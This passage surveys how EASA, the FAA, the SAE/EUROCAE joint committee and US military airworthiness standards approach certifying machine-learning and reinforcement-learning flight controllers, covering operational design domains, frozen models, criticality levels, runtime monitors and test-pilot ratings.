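Aviation authorities have mostly begun with uses of AI that would do little harm if they failed. On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on how developers should show that an AI system is trustworthy, including by assessing risks, controlling the training data and keeping a person in charge. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the framework will at first limit how critical an AI system can be. The framework does not permit safety-related systems to keep learning in service, so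 developers have to train updates offline and introduce them through a controlled change.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary, says the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It says the exclusions also include systems that could fail catastrophically. A second proposal would connect the general framework to existing rules for aircraft and operations.

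In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03, a draft of its concept paper, and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the person may be remote or absent. The draft is guidance for discussion and has no legal force.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) describes how the draft deals with missing traceability. Developers must define the "operational design domain", the exact conditions in which the system is meant to work, and collect evidence across those conditions. For the level turn, this might include ranges of speed, weight, altitude, bank and turbulence. A precise domain makes clear where the evidence applies, and a monitor can detect when the jet leaves that domain. But someone still has to decide what counts as a good turn within the domain.

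The FAA has proceeded case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The first approvals will be for learned systems in less critical jobs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would count as learned, but the roadmap contains no detailed requirements for approving one.

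In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described the measurements it expects, including how closely a model's output matches the expected output in its data. For a behavioural clone, the expected output is the pilot's recorded action, though clones that match recordings well can fly badly. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no expected output for each state, so its developer would need another way to define an error.

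A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a common standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release is planned for mid-2026 and that it will cover only Levels C and D. The committee had not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. Its work has concentrated on supervised learning done before the system enters service.

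| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, November 2025 | Left for later | Not permitted |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Included | Earlier issues required a fixed model |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, 2024 | No detailed requirements | Fixed models first |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | First release planned for mid-2026 | Outside the main focus | Outside the main focus |

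A controller that flies a jet near the ground belongs at Level A or B, because a failure could destroy the aircraft. None of these documents yet gives a settled way to approve a learned controller at those levels. Halldale quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA expects no approvals before 2035, even for systems that share decisions with a person.

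Researchers have proposed ways to fill the gap. Ribeiro and colleagues sort reinforcement-learning systems into four levels by their authority and the harm they could do, and require more evidence at each higher level. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building a structured safety argument and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. This is a useful first case, but that task is much easier to specify than good handling.

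### Military approval

EASA's rules do not apply to military aircraft. In the United States, each service approves its own aircraft using a shared handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, which dates from 2014 and covers subjects including structures, propulsion, flight control and software. Engineers select the criteria that apply to the aircraft and show how they meet each one. If the jet does not meet a criterion, a named official can accept the remaining risk, and greater risks need a more senior official. This lets the services fly experimental controllers that no civil authority would approve for carrying passengers.

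A companion standard, MIL-STD-882E, bases the amount of software checking on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The strictest category covers software that controls dangerous equipment when no person or other system can intervene. If an accident could also be catastrophic, the standard requires analysis of the requirements, design and code as well as thorough safety testing. An independent safeguard can place the software in a less demanding category, so a well-checked monitor may reduce the evidence needed for the learned agent it monitors.

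Neither document has separate criteria for reinforcement learning, and in both the software work starts from requirements, so the original difficulty remains. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon system to be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. This doesn't ban learning in flight, but it would be hard to keep retesting a controller that changed on every sortie.

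Military practice has a stronger tradition of accepting pilots' judgment of quality. US flying-quality standards link test pilots' Cooper–Harper ratings to levels of acceptable handling, so pilots' opinions count as evidence alongside measurements. A service could similarly ask test pilots to judge a learned controller, from the cockpit and from recordings, without anyone having to write down the complete rule for a good turn. But Cooper–Harper ratings depend on how hard the pilot has to work, so a pilot who only watches the controller fly would need a different scale.
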